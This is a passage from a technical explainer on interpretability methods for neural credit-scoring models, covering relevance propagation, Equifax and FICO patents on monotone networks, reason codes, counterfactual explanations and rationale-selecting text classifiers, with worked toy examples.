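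Researchers choose among these versions largely by trying them. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, extended LRP to an older kind of image classifier and got the best heat maps with ε = 100, even though this broke the conservation principle. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, combined two versions in one network, using the stabilised rule for the final classification layer and the separated rule for the convolutional layers, which process the image. Some layers need their own rules. When a layer passes on only the largest of several values, the Clever Hans paper assigns all the relevance to the neuron that had that value.

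None of this is improper, since engineers tune most methods. But two lenders who both say they use LRP may have calculated different things, so a score is hard to interpret unless the lender also names the rule and its settings.

### What the application claimed

Claim 1 of the published application covers an apparatus that takes an initial relevance score from a network's output and passes it back to the inputs, with each neuron distributing what it received "using a distribution function". The claim doesn't specify the function, so its wording would seem to cover an apparatus that ignored the weights and gave every upstream neuron an equal share. In network B, that apparatus would assign half of any applicant's score to each input, so the shares would add up to the score but reveal nothing about the applicant.

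The later claims in *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* add requirements that would exclude it, along with much else.

| Published claim | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 2 | The function conserves relevance |
| 4 | The function depends on the weights, the neurons' values and the relevance received |
| 9 | A larger contribution never gets a smaller share, under stated conditions |
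| 14 | One of two formulas, in which the bias is split evenly or keeps its share |
| 15 | Separate treatment of positive and negative contributions |
| 17 | The stabilising number ε |
| 22 | The inputs' scores add up to within 5 per cent of the initial score |

A patent applicant whose first claim is too broad can often save it by adding one of these requirements, and the choice affects what competitors may do. Requiring strict conservation would exclude the stabilised rule, even though it gave the best heat maps in *Analyzing Classifiers*. The 5 per cent tolerance in claim 22 would cover that rule only when ε is small compared with the sums. A lender that didn't pass the bias's share on to the inputs would be using a formula from claim 14, but its scores for the loan applicant at (2, 1) would add up to 0 instead of 1, which is well outside claim 22's tolerance.

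Several other claims cover uses of the scores. One covers highlighting the inputs that matter, another covers compressing a file so that the important parts lose less detail, and a third covers using the scores to decide where to take further measurements. Only some of these uses involve a person who wants a reason, and claim 1 involves no such person.

The European Patent Office granted the patent, EP 3271863 B1, on 28 July 2021. *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021), the office's summary record of the patent, lists two documents cited during examination. One is the inventors' paper of July 2015. The other, from December 2019, uses relevance scores to decide which parts of a network to delete. Both appeared after the filing date, so neither could show that the invention was already public. An examiner can still read later work to see what an invention is useful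 for, and shrinking a network is a more conventional engineering benefit than informing a borrower. Fraunhofer's description also mentions shrinking a network, suggesting that one could leave out connections without harming the predictions.

The same record lists granted patents in Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but only an application in the United States. The abstract of the Russian patent, *Relevancy Assessment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), gives the technical result as "to ensure relevance assessment for artificial neural networks". By this description, producing the scores achieves the result even if they are wrong.

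### Deleting the inputs with the highest scores

The inventors did test whether the scores are right. If an input really supported a prediction, removing it should lower the network's score, and removing the inputs with the highest relevance first should lower it fastest. Bach and colleagues began with handwritten digits, flipping the pixels that LRP ranked highest. For photographs, the test in *Analyzing Classifiers* replaces one region after another with random noise and averages the result over many random replacements. The measure of quality is the average drop,

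*A* = (1/*I*) Σᵢ (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾)),

where *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the picture after *i* replacements and *I* is the number of steps. A larger *A* means a better ranking. LRP's rankings beat random ones, which shows that the scores contain some information about the classifier but isn't a demanding standard.

The test works as intended on the applicant at (0.4, 0.3). Setting credit use to zero first takes the score from 0.7 to 0.3 and then to 0, so the drops from the original score are 0.4 and 0.7, and *A* = 0.55. Starting with late payments gives drops of 0.3 and 0.7, so *A* = 0.5. The test would therefore reveal the flaw in the even split in network A, which ranked late payments first.

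The test does not help with the applicant at (2, 1). Whichever input goes first, the score stays at 1 and then falls to 0, so *A* = 0.5. The test also depends only on the order of the inputs. A rationale of (0.69, 0.01) for the milder refusal would score the same as (0.4, 0.3), although a customer would draw very different conclusions from it.

A more general criticism is that deletion creates strange inputs. The network was not trained on photographs with squares of noise in them, so its score may fall because the picture is odd and not because the missing part mattered. Averaging over many kinds of noise makes the result depend less on any one replacement. For the older kind of classifier, Bach and colleagues drew the replacements from a statistical model fitted to real image features. This only partly solves the problem, because a plausible patch can still look out of place next to its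 neighbours.

### Retraining the network or scrambling its weights

Retraining also avoids the problem of strange inputs. The experimenter deletes the highest-ranked inputs from every training example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on pictures with parts missing, any drop should come from the missing information.

But retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose late payments and high credit use almost always occur together. A network trained without the credit figures could use late payments instead and predict nearly as well, and the experimenter would conclude that credit use hadn't mattered, even if the original network used nothing else. The shape of the deleted area can also mislead. If it has the outline of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise the outline, so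 its accuracy stays high even though the ranking found exactly the right pixels. Retraining is therefore better for measuring how much information the data contain than for showing which information a particular network used.

In a randomisation test, the experimenter replaces the trained weights in some layers with random numbers and recalculates the scores. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned in those layers.

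Network B shows how LRP can fail. If the experimenter changes the last layer so that the output is 5 times the first inner neuron minus 3 times the second, the output at (2, 1) is 15 − 6 = 9, and the network is now useless for scoring loans. With the biases ignored, LRP assigns 6 to credit use and 3 to late payments. Heat-map software normally rescales the numbers, so the picture would look the same as before, with two-thirds for credit use. The proportions come entirely from the first layer, where each neuron receives twice as much from credit use as from late payments.

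The inner neurons still compute what they did before, so it is reasonable to expect some similarity in a map of where the evidence comes from, and the test doesn't specify how much the map should change. But a lender needs to know why the network refused the applicant, and the explanation has to account for the last layer because it helps decide that.

There is evidence of the same weakness in unscrambled networks. LRP calculates separate scores for each possible class, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, so a user can start from "dog" or from "cat". Changing the class swaps one set of weights in the last layer for another. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP's explanations of image classifiers don't discriminate between classes. The maps for "dog" and "cat" may both highlight the same animal, which leaves the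 contrastive question unanswered.

That paper proposes a remedy, contrastive LRP, which contrasts the chosen class with a model of the opposite visual concept. It did better than the original method in the paper's own evaluation, but its explanations for similar classes were still similar. It is therefore probably more useful for explaining why the network rejected a very different class than why it rejected a similar one.

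### Networks that multiply

The basic rule divides up a sum, but modern networks also multiply. If a neuron computes 3 × 2 = 6, removing either value would bring the result to zero, so it isn't obvious how to share the 6 between them. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) dealt with an early case, layers that rescale a neuron's value according to those of its neighbours. It replaced the product with a linear approximation and reported that this clearly outperformed the original method on three data sets.

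Multiplication is much more important in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, because values calculated from the text determine how much weight other values get. In 2025, Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* described LRP as extremely efficient and said that it can be applied even to language models with billions of parameters. LRP needs only one pass back through the network, while methods that alter the input may need thousands of runs. But the article is a retrospective for general readers and reports no deletion or randomisation tests on transformers. Calculating a score for every word doesn't show that the scores are faithful. LRP also needs extra rules to handle products, which give engineers more choices of the kind that separated the rows of the table above.

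### The copyright tag in the horse pictures

LRP's best-known success came from comparing two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds summary statistics of small image patches to a linear model. Bach and colleagues measured each classifier's average precision, which is high when pictures that contain the object rank above those that don't, and then looked at the heat maps.

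| Class | Fisher vectors, per cent | Neural network, per cent | Where the Fisher vector maps pointed | Where the network's maps pointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | Wool, and grass nearby | The animal's outline |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | Bottom-left corner of the picture | The horse |

The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognizing horses. But the map for the Fisher vector classifier showed nearly all the relevance in the corner of the picture, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. Many of the horse pictures evidently had one, because the average map for the class was also bright in that corner. The fault didn't show up in the ordinary accuracy test because the test pictures had the tags too.

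The researchers then removed the tag from a picture. The Fisher vector classifier's heat map changed completely, while the network's barely changed. They concluded that the older classifier's predictions would get considerably worse without the tag, but that the network could still recognise the horse. They recommended using heat maps when collecting data and choosing between models.

The neural network in this case relied on the horse, and a different kind of model relied on the tag, though people often tell the story as a warning about neural networks. Fraunhofer HHI's retrospective, in a passage about explaining neural decisions, calls the model that used the tag "an image classification model" without mentioning that it wasn't a neural network. The case still shows that relevance scores can uncover a shortcut that accuracy figures conceal. A neural network could learn the same shortcut,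 since nothing in its training favors horses over tags.

The researchers only needed the map to show them roughly where to look, so their discovery didn't depend on the exact scores. They had many pictures to average and could easily tell that a copyright tag is a bad reason to classify a picture as a horse. They could also check what they found by editing the picture. A refused applicant usually has only one set of scores and no way to run such a check.

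## Comparing the case with an altered one

The researchers who found the copyright tag confirmed their suspicion by removing the tag from a picture and running the classifier again. A lender can test a loan application in the same way, by changing an input and recalculating the score. Reason codes and counterfactuals both come from such tests. For a reason code, the lender calculates how many points the applicant lost because a factor fell short of its best possible value. For a counterfactual, the lender looks for an altered application that it would have accepted.

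### Points lost against the best value

Lenders that use logistic regression have a standard way of choosing reason codes, called "points below maximum" in McBurnett, Turner and colleagues' *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's value from the best value and multiplies the difference by the factor's weight. The lender then reports the factors with the largest results.

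A network has no single weight for each factor, so the lender has to run it again with the factor changed. McBurnett and Turner (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, give the formula that Equifax, their employer, uses for its networks:

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ\*, …, *x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₙ).

Here *x*ᵢ\* is the best value of factor *i*, and every other factor keeps the applicant's own value. Equifax's *f* is a credit score, so higher is better. The example network gives a refusal score, so the best value of each input is 0, and the points lost for an input are the drop in the score when that input is set to 0.

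An applicant with credit use of 0.6 and late payments of 0.3 scores 0.9. Setting credit use to 0 lowers the score by 0.6, and setting late payments to 0 instead lowers it by 0.3. The letter should therefore name credit use first and late payments second. For the applicant with credit use of 2 and late payments of 1, both drops are 0, as they were earlier when this test was called removal. The lender therefore still has no reason code to send that applicant, even though the network is monotone.

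Equifax's patents contain a second version of the formula. In *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, the calculation starts from an imaginary applicant with the best value for every factor, then replaces one value at a time with the real applicant's. The two versions agree for logistic regression, because the other factors cancel out, but they can differ for a neural network.

| Applicant | Drops from the applicant's own values | Losses from the best values |
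|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| (2, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The middle column shows whether fixing one factor alone would help, and the right-hand column shows whether one factor alone would have caused the unfavorable decision. A letter based on the right-hand column would give the applicant at (2, 1) two equally important reasons. That is accurate and better than an empty letter, but the applicant still wouldn't learn from it that both factors have to change.

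The exact zeros come partly from the example's capped score. Equifax builds its networks from logistic functions, which flatten out but never become completely level. If the lender replaces the capped score with 1/(1 + e^(−4(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5))), every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the drops at (2, 1) become about 0.12 for credit use and 0.002 for late payments. The lender can now rank the two factors, but paying off all the credit still leaves the score at 0.88, far above the cut-off of 0.5.

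### Training a network to move one way

The formula needs the best value of each factor. In an unconstrained network, that value may lie in the middle of the range and depend on the applicant's other data. Equifax considers it computationally intractable to find that value for each of millions of consumers while the system is running. In a monotone network, the best value is always at one end of the range, so no search is needed.

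Equifax has patented two ways to get such a network. The older one is in *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment* (US 10,963,791). The developers first check which way each factor moves with the outcome in the data, for instance whether people with more late payments default more often. They cap, group or drop factors without a consistent trend. Then they train a network and calculate how fast its output changes with each factor, for every consumer in the sample. With one inner layer, and before the final logistic step, this rate is

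Σⱼ βᵢⱼ δⱼ *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ),

where βᵢⱼ is the weight from factor *i* to inner neuron *j*, δⱼ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and *h*ⱼ is the neuron's value. The part *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ) is always positive and never more than 1/4, so only the weights can make a term negative. If the rate changes sign, the developers remove a factor or change the number of neurons or layers, and train again.

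Equifax points out that this process can always finish, because a network with one neuron in each inner layer is monotone whatever its weights. But such a network ranks applicants exactly as a weighted sum would, which loses the advantage of using a network. The check also covers only the consumers in the sample, so the score could still move the wrong way for a future applicant.

Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks* (US 10,558,913), put the constraint into the training itself. They follow every path from an input to the output and multiply the weights along it. If no product is negative, and every neuron's output rises with its sum, then raising an input can never lower the output. (For factors that should lower the output, the signs are reversed.) The training minimises

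*L*(*w*) + λ · LSE(*w*),

where *L* is the ordinary loss, *w* stands for all the weights, and LSE is a smooth function that grows when the worst path becomes more negative. The number λ decides how much the constraint matters. If the ordinary loss ends up too high, the computer lowers λ and trains again. If some path still has a negative product, it raises λ.

The two credit networks show that the path test is stricter than necessary. In network A, each path has weights of −1 into and −1 out of the inner neuron, and their product is 1. In network B, each path through the second neuron has weights of 1 and −1, and their product is −1. Network B therefore fails the test, although it computes the same function as network A on the lender's inputs. The older method would accept both networks because it checks the combined rate of change, which is 1 below the cap and 0 above it.

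Constraining the signs of weights can also limit what a network can learn. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Runje and Shankaranarayana, states that the usual construction can approximate only convex functions when it uses popular non-linear steps that don't level off, such as ReLU. A convex function can get steeper but never flatter, so it can't reproduce a score that rises and then levels off at 1. Runje and Shankaranarayana fix this by adding two more kinds of non-linear step. Equifax avoids the problem by using logistic and similar functions, which level off at both ends.

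Monotone networks are much older than these patents. In *Monotonic Networks* (1997), Sill proved that a network built to be monotone can approximate any continuous, differentiable monotone function, and tested it on corporate bond ratings. A patent application with a British priority date of April 2002, *Method Of Training A Neural Network*, claims a network in which the relationship between inputs and outputs is "constrained according to the expectations" of its users or developers. Equifax therefore had to claim something narrower than monotone networks in general.

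### What Equifax claimed

Equifax owns a third patent from the same line of work, *Optimizing neural networks for generating analytical or predictive outputs* (Jordan, Turner and McBurnett, 2021, US 11,049,019). The first claim of each of the three patents covers a different part of the process.

| Patent | What claim 1 requires of the network | Codes in claim 1? | Final step of claim 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
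| US 10,963,791 | It is monotone in each factor | Yes | Sending the score and codes to a user device for display |
| US 10,558,913 | A computer trains it with a path constraint | No | Sending the score to a remote computer |
| US 11,049,019 | A computer adjusts its factors, neurons or layers until it is monotone | Yes | Generating a code for each factor |

Claim 1 of US 10,963,791 comes closer than most of the claims examined so far to requiring that a person see the codes, because a device has to receive and display them. However, the device could belong to a loan officer, so the claim would still cover a lender that never wrote to the applicant. The claim does not specify how the developers made the network monotone or how they measure each factor's impact. It allows either version of the points-lost formula and, on an ordinary reading, Shapley values.

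Claim 5 is limited to the version that starts from the best values. It also requires the computer to leave out one factor because another had a larger impact. For the applicant at (2, 1), the impacts tie at 1, so neither factor can be left out for that reason. A lender that handled only such applicants would not carry out claim 5.

The words "each predictor variable" limit claim 1 in another way. A competitor's network that has 50 factors and is monotone in 49 of them seems to fall outside the literal wording. Equifax's own later method may also fall outside it. In that method, McBurnett and Turner group related factors into "concepts", such as the number of satisfactory payments reported, and require the score to be monotone only in the concepts.

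None of the claims in US 10,558,913 mentions explanation codes. The codes appear only in the description, where Equifax gives them as a benefit of monotone training. A company that used the training method for speed or stability, and never explained a decision, would need permission just as much as a lender that sent letters carefully explaining its decisions.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

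A constraint can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because unconstrained training could have chosen the same weights. But it can improve predictions about new people if it stops the network from learning chance patterns in that data. Most of the available figures come from Equifax, which sells monotone networks under the name NeuroDecision.

McBurnett and colleagues, all at Equifax, compared a monotone network with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on data from 45,000 customers of a European consumer lender. The network's Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking of borrowers and 1 for a perfect one, was slightly lower, at 0.421 against 0.424 for XGBoost. But the network used 30 factors and XGBoost used 80, and the two are different types of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the monotonicity constraint.

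A second comparison is closer to what a lender would want. The researchers trained two networks on the same 56 factors to predict late payment on subprime car loans, one with the constraint and one without. The unconstrained network did better on the data used to develop it but worse on later data. McBurnett and colleagues add that every unconstrained network they have compared did worse than the constrained one within a few months of deployment.

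McBurnett and Turner's result is plausible, but they let the unconstrained network fit the data as closely as possible, and a careful developer would have restrained it by other means. The result is also hard to reconcile with their earlier presentation, where they say, without giving figures, that relaxing the constraint while admitting many more factors improves the model substantially. An independent test would compare the constrained network with a well-regularised unconstrained one, using the same factors and later data.

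The unconstrained car-loan network had a fault that wouldn't show up in accuracy figures. It gave people better credit scores for having larger amounts past due, because that factor overlapped with others in the data. People could have read its reason codes as advice to owe more. A lender might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to prevent this.

McBurnett and colleagues go too far in concluding that a consumer who acts on the codes from a properly built model will always see the score improve. The capped network is a counterexample. With logistic neurons the claim is nearly true, since the score improves at least slightly, but the applicant at (2, 1) would gain only 0.002 from clearing the late payments, which is of no practical use.

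### FICO's simpler neurons

FICO's *Trusted AI* describes the company's own way to train monotone networks. The developer gives each input a polarity of +1 if it should raise the score, −1 if it should lower it, and 0 if it may do either. A connection between neurons of the same polarity must have a positive weight, and one between opposite polarities a negative weight. The computer re-estimates the polarities of the inner neurons during training. Because some inputs can have a polarity of 0, a FICO network need not be monotone in every factor, which would help to keep it outside claim 1 of US 10,963,791.

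FICO's main way of making networks explainable, though, is to make each inner neuron simple enough to put into words. In the method that Zoldi and Rahman patented, training pushes the weights towards zero, and the computer keeps any neuron with no more than *N* remaining inputs. A small separate network replaces each neuron that has more. *N* is often 2, because most people can't picture more than two dimensions. The first claim calls *N* "a threshold for human explanation", one of the few references to human understanding in any of these claims, but it doesn't require anyone to test the threshold on people.

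FICO (2019) proposed using such networks directly for lending decisions. Its example includes an inner neuron that combines the share of accounts never delinquent with the number of current revolving accounts that have balances of at least $500.

In its 2025 presentation, FICO attaches a phrase to each state of a neuron. Each input can be low, typical or high, which gives nine states for a neuron with two inputs and 3⁶ = 729 for one with six. One of the nine phrases for a neuron about debt collections and credit history is "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". FICO also trains the network so that only three or four neurons dominate any one score, to match the number of reasons lenders usually give.

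A network can meet FICO's limit of two inputs per neuron and still be confusing. Both inner neurons in network B take the same two inputs. For the applicant at (2, 1), a phrase such as "high credit use and many late payments" would describe both neurons, but the first adds 3 to the refusal score and the second subtracts 2. The applicant would see the same phrase listed both as a reason for refusal and as a point in their favour.

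*First-to-Saturate Principle for Consistent Explanations of Neural Networks* (Nalborski, 2023) addresses neurons that have reached their limit, which Nalborski, who works at FICO, compares to a sponge that can't absorb more water. In his example, three inputs bring a neuron to 0.956 out of a maximum of 1, and three more bring it only to 0.964. His method treats 0.95 as full and lists only the inputs needed to get there. It uses the whole training set to find the usual order of those inputs, and removes connections the neuron doesn't need.

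In the credit network with the cap, this method gives the applicant at (2, 1) a code, whereas the points-lost formula gave none. If high credit use usually fills the neuron, the 2 units of credit use reach the cap and the list ends there. If late payments come first in the training data, the 1 unit of late payments is enough, and the list contains late payments instead. So the code depends on other borrowers' data, and it leaves out a second reason that was sufficient by itself. McBurnett and colleagues reject any explanation that uses other consumers' data, which would seem to exclude this one.

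The omitted inputs don't make Nalborski's rationale unfaithful, because his network also leaves them out when it calculates the score. In one of his examples, the neuron's sum excludes a contribution of −0.8. FICO, like Equifax, changes the network so that a simple explanation of it becomes true. This change may make the predictions worse, but neither Nalborski's presentation nor the one from 2025 measures that effect.

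FICO is still patenting in this area. *Fast automatic explanation of scored observations* (Fahner and Zoldi, 2021) describes a trade-off between short explanations and accurate ranking. Patent Leaderboard (*Scott Michael Zoldi*) lists a September 2025 patent on training networks with constraints.

### Searching for the nearest acceptance

A reason code identifies a factor that counted against the applicant, but not how much would have to change for the loan to be approved. The applicant at (0.6, 0.3) has two codes. Clearing the late payments alone would leave a score of 0.6, and the applicant would be refused again, but reducing credit use to 0.2 would be enough for approval.

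In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the search for such a change into a formula. A computer looks for the altered input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the score the applicant needs and *d* is the distance between the actual application *x* and the altered one. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the computer raises it until the altered score is close enough.

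For the applicant at (2, 1), with a target of 0.5, the answer depends on λ. Suppose the lender measures distance by adding up the changes in the two inputs. Leaving the application alone misses the target by 0.5, so the quantity to be minimized is λ/4. Reaching the target makes it 2.5, because the sum of the inputs has to fall from 3 to 0.5. If λ is below about 10, the quantity is therefore smallest when nothing changes. At λ = 100, it is smallest when the inputs sum to 0.505, which is still a refusal, so the lender has to run the network on the result before putting it in a letter.

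A search that follows the gradient may not get that far. The score is flat around (2, 1), so a small step in any direction brings the score no closer to the target and increases the distance from (2, 1). The search has to start from somewhere else or try larger steps.

The advice then depends on how distance is measured. By straight-line distance, the nearest point where the inputs sum to 0.5 is (0.75, −0.25), but the number of late payments can't be negative, so the nearest possible point is (0.5, 0). If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, every possible point on the boundary is equally near.

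| Altered application | Fall in credit use | Fall in late payments | Summed change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.80 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.90 |
| (0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell preferred to add up the changes in the inputs after dividing each by that input's typical spread, so that a change of one year and a change of one dollar don't count the same. They measured the spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. If this is 1 for credit use and 0.5 for late payments, a unit of late payments counts twice as much as a unit of credit use, and the answer with the smallest total change becomes (0, 0.5). If more than half of all applicants have no late payments, the spread is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The lender then has to choose another scale,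 which can change the answer.

### What is present and what is missing

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (2018), an IBM-led paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues, divides the explanation of a prediction into two parts. A pertinent positive is a small part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the prediction. A pertinent negative is something absent from the input that would change the prediction if it were present. In a handwritten 4, for example, the strokes are the pertinent positive, and the missing line across the top, which would turn it into a 9, is a pertinent negative.

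To find a pertinent negative, a computer looks for the addition δ to the input *x* that minimises

*c* · loss(*x* + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖₂².

The first term is large until the prediction changes. The second and third terms keep the addition small, the second as a sum of changes and the third as a sum of squares. AE is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary examples and reproduces unusual ones poorly, so the last term discourages unrealistic inputs. A similar formula finds the pertinent positive, except that δ must be part of the original input and must produce the original prediction on its own.

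Without the autoencoder, the smallest part that still leads to a refusal for the applicant at (2, 1) is just over a quarter of a unit of each input. The squared term favours an even split, since 0.25² + 0.25² is less than 0.5² + 0². The applicant at (0.6, 0.3) gets the same pertinent positive, although their situations are very different. The pertinent positive shows how little would have been enough for a refusal, which isn't much use to someone trying to get a loan.

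Neither applicant has a pertinent negative, because adding credit use or late payments can only raise the refusal score. An accepted applicant at (0.2, 0.1) does have one, because adding slightly more than 0.1 to each input would have led to a refusal. The lender could say that the applicant got the loan partly because their credit use and late payments were no higher. The method would help refused applicants more if the network had inputs that count in their favour. If savings were an input, for example, they could be the missing feature that explains a refusal.

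### Claims to recommendations

Anyone who can run the network can check a counterfactual by testing whether the altered case receives a different prediction. A patent drafter could therefore claim more than a calculation by requiring that the prediction change.

Equifax's claims covering advice contain no such requirement. Claim 16 of US 10,963,791 adds "risk-modification recommendations" to the score and codes, and requires only that the recommendations be based on the codes. It would cover a lender that told the applicant at (2, 1) to "reduce your credit use", even though the applicant could follow this advice completely and be refused again. A lender that searched directly for a counterfactual, without using the codes, would give better advice but fall outside the claim.

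A claim that required a changed prediction would still leave out much of what a loan applicant needs. It would cover advice to change the inputs to (0.5, 0), which means undoing a late payment. To exclude this, the drafter could add a step in which the lender marks the inputs a person can change and the computer alters only those.

### Advice that nobody can follow

Marking the inputs helps the applicant at (0.6, 0.3), who can get a loan by reducing credit use to 0.2. It leaves the applicant at (2, 1) with no counterfactual, because the late payments alone are enough for a refusal. An honest lender would have to report that nothing this applicant can do now would get them a loan.

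The search can also include time. Suppose the lender counts a late payment half as much with each year, and the applicant makes no new ones. After one year, the applicant's value for late payments is 0.5, and they would have to reduce their credit use to zero. After two years, the value is 0.25, and they could keep credit use of 0.25. A person can follow this advice, although it takes longer than the applicant hoped.

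Reason codes have the same weakness, although Equifax says they should be actionable. McBurnett and Turner list "Age of revolving accounts" among their examples, which a borrower can change only by waiting. Another of their factors is the time since the government issued the consumer's social security number. A lender may have to keep such factors in the codes, but it can leave them out of its advice.

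Changing one input may also change another. Someone who closes a credit card to reduce their available credit may shorten their credit history too. The formulas above treat the inputs as independent, so the result is reliable only if the lender knows which inputs change together.

When several changes would work, the best choice depends on the loan applicant. One person can repay a debt quickly, while another would find it easier to keep up with payments for a year. A lender could suggest two or three options, or ask what the applicant can change before it searches for one.

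Monotone networks make each of these answers more dependable. In an unconstrained network, a credit use of 0.2 might lead to a loan and 0.1 to a refusal, so advice to reach 0.2 holds only for an applicant who hits that figure exactly. With a monotone network, the lender can write "0.2 or less", because lowering credit use further can't turn an approval into a refusal.

### When the lender retrains the network

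The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary between refusal and acceptance, so a small change in the network can turn it into a refusal. Suppose the lender retrains the network and credit use now counts slightly more, with a score of min(1, 1.2*x*₁ + *x*₂). An applicant who moved from (2, 1) to (0.5, 0) now scores 0.6 and is refused again. One who moved to (0, 0.5) instead scores 0.5 and gets the loan. The two routes had the same summed change under the old network, and neither applicant could have known which would still lead to a loan after retraining.

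Lenders have good reasons to retrain their models. McBurnett and colleagues need 25 months of credit data to build a model and prefer to test it on at least another year of data, so the economy may already have changed by the time the model goes into use.

Some measurements suggest how much reasons can vary between models of the same borrowers. In the car-loan comparison, 99.79 per cent of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed from the monotone network's in content or order. In another test, McBurnett and colleagues used logistic regression as a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network, and found differences in 95 per cent of the returned codes. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debt collections, while the surrogate's was the use of bank cards, which wasn't among the network's top four.

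These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary retraining. They come from comparing different kinds of model rather than successive versions of one, and two codes in swapped order count as a difference. They also measure changes in the codes, not in counterfactuals, and a counterfactual can remain valid when the codes change if it lies far enough inside the region of acceptance.

A lender can add that distance on purpose. If it expects the weight on credit use to rise by no more than a fifth, it can advise the applicant to aim for credit use of 0.41 with no late payments, because 1.2 × 0.41 is just under 0.5. The applicant has to repay a little more, but the advice still holds after the retraining.

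## Systems trained to supply a rationale

Attributions, reason codes and counterfactuals explain a prediction after it has been made. Developers can instead train a system to produce a rationale along with its prediction. The rationale may be a few words picked from a text, a sum of contributions from groups of inputs, the rules of a second model, or a sentence written by a language model. Whether it is faithful depends on what the training rewards, and it is easier to reward a rationale for being short or familiar than for being faithful.

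### Predicting from selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. The selector, which they call the generator, takes in the whole text and picks some of its words as the rationale. The predictor, which they call the encoder, makes the prediction from those words alone. In their opening example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

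Nobody marks the right words in the training data. The system has only the reviews and their star ratings, and a cost that favours good rationales. For a text *x* with rating *y*, let *z*ₜ be 1 if the selector picks word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a selection is

(pred(*z*, *x*) − *y*)² + λ₁ Σₜ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|.

The squared term is the error of a prediction made from the selected words alone. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for every selected word. The λ₂ term adds a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words, so an unbroken phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words.

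With ratings scaled to run from 0 to 1, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that. At λ₁ = 0.0003, the six-word phrase about the beer's colour adds a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0030. Six isolated words add 6 × 0.0003 + 12 × 0.0006 = 0.0090. A prediction that is half a star out adds 0.01, so the selector will break up a phrase only if the scattered words noticeably improve the prediction.

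Training the selector is awkward because a word is either in or out. The computer can't nudge a selection slightly and see how the cost responds, as it does with weights. It can't try every selection either, since a review of 145 words, about the average length, has roughly 4 × 10⁴³ of them. The selector therefore gives probabilities, and the computer draws a few selections at random, calculates the cost of each, and makes the cheap ones more likely. The rule for doing this is

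∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost(*z*) × ∂ log *p*(*z*|*x*)/∂θ],

where θ stands for the selector's weights, *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability of a selection, and E is the average over random draws.

Suppose the selector has two possible selections, with costs of 0.02 and 0.10, and a single weight θ that gives the lower-cost one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 both have a probability of one half. The derivative of log *p* is then 0.5 for the lower-cost selection and −0.5 for the other, so the average of cost times derivative is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 = −0.02. Raising θ therefore lowers the expected cost, so training raises θ and makes the lower-cost selection more likely. The predictor learns from the same random draws in the ordinary way.

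### The beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the system on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. For 994 reviews, people had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence described. The researchers used these labels to measure precision, the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. One version of the selector picked each word independently, and a recurrent version took its earlier picks into account. The researchers compared both with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here scored single words and pairs of words, and with an attention network, which gives each word a weight but still uses the whole text.

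| Method | Look, per cent | Smell, per cent | Palate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent picks | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All four methods picked 13 or 14 per cent of the words for look and 7 per cent for smell and palate. The predictions were almost as accurate as those of a network that used the full text.

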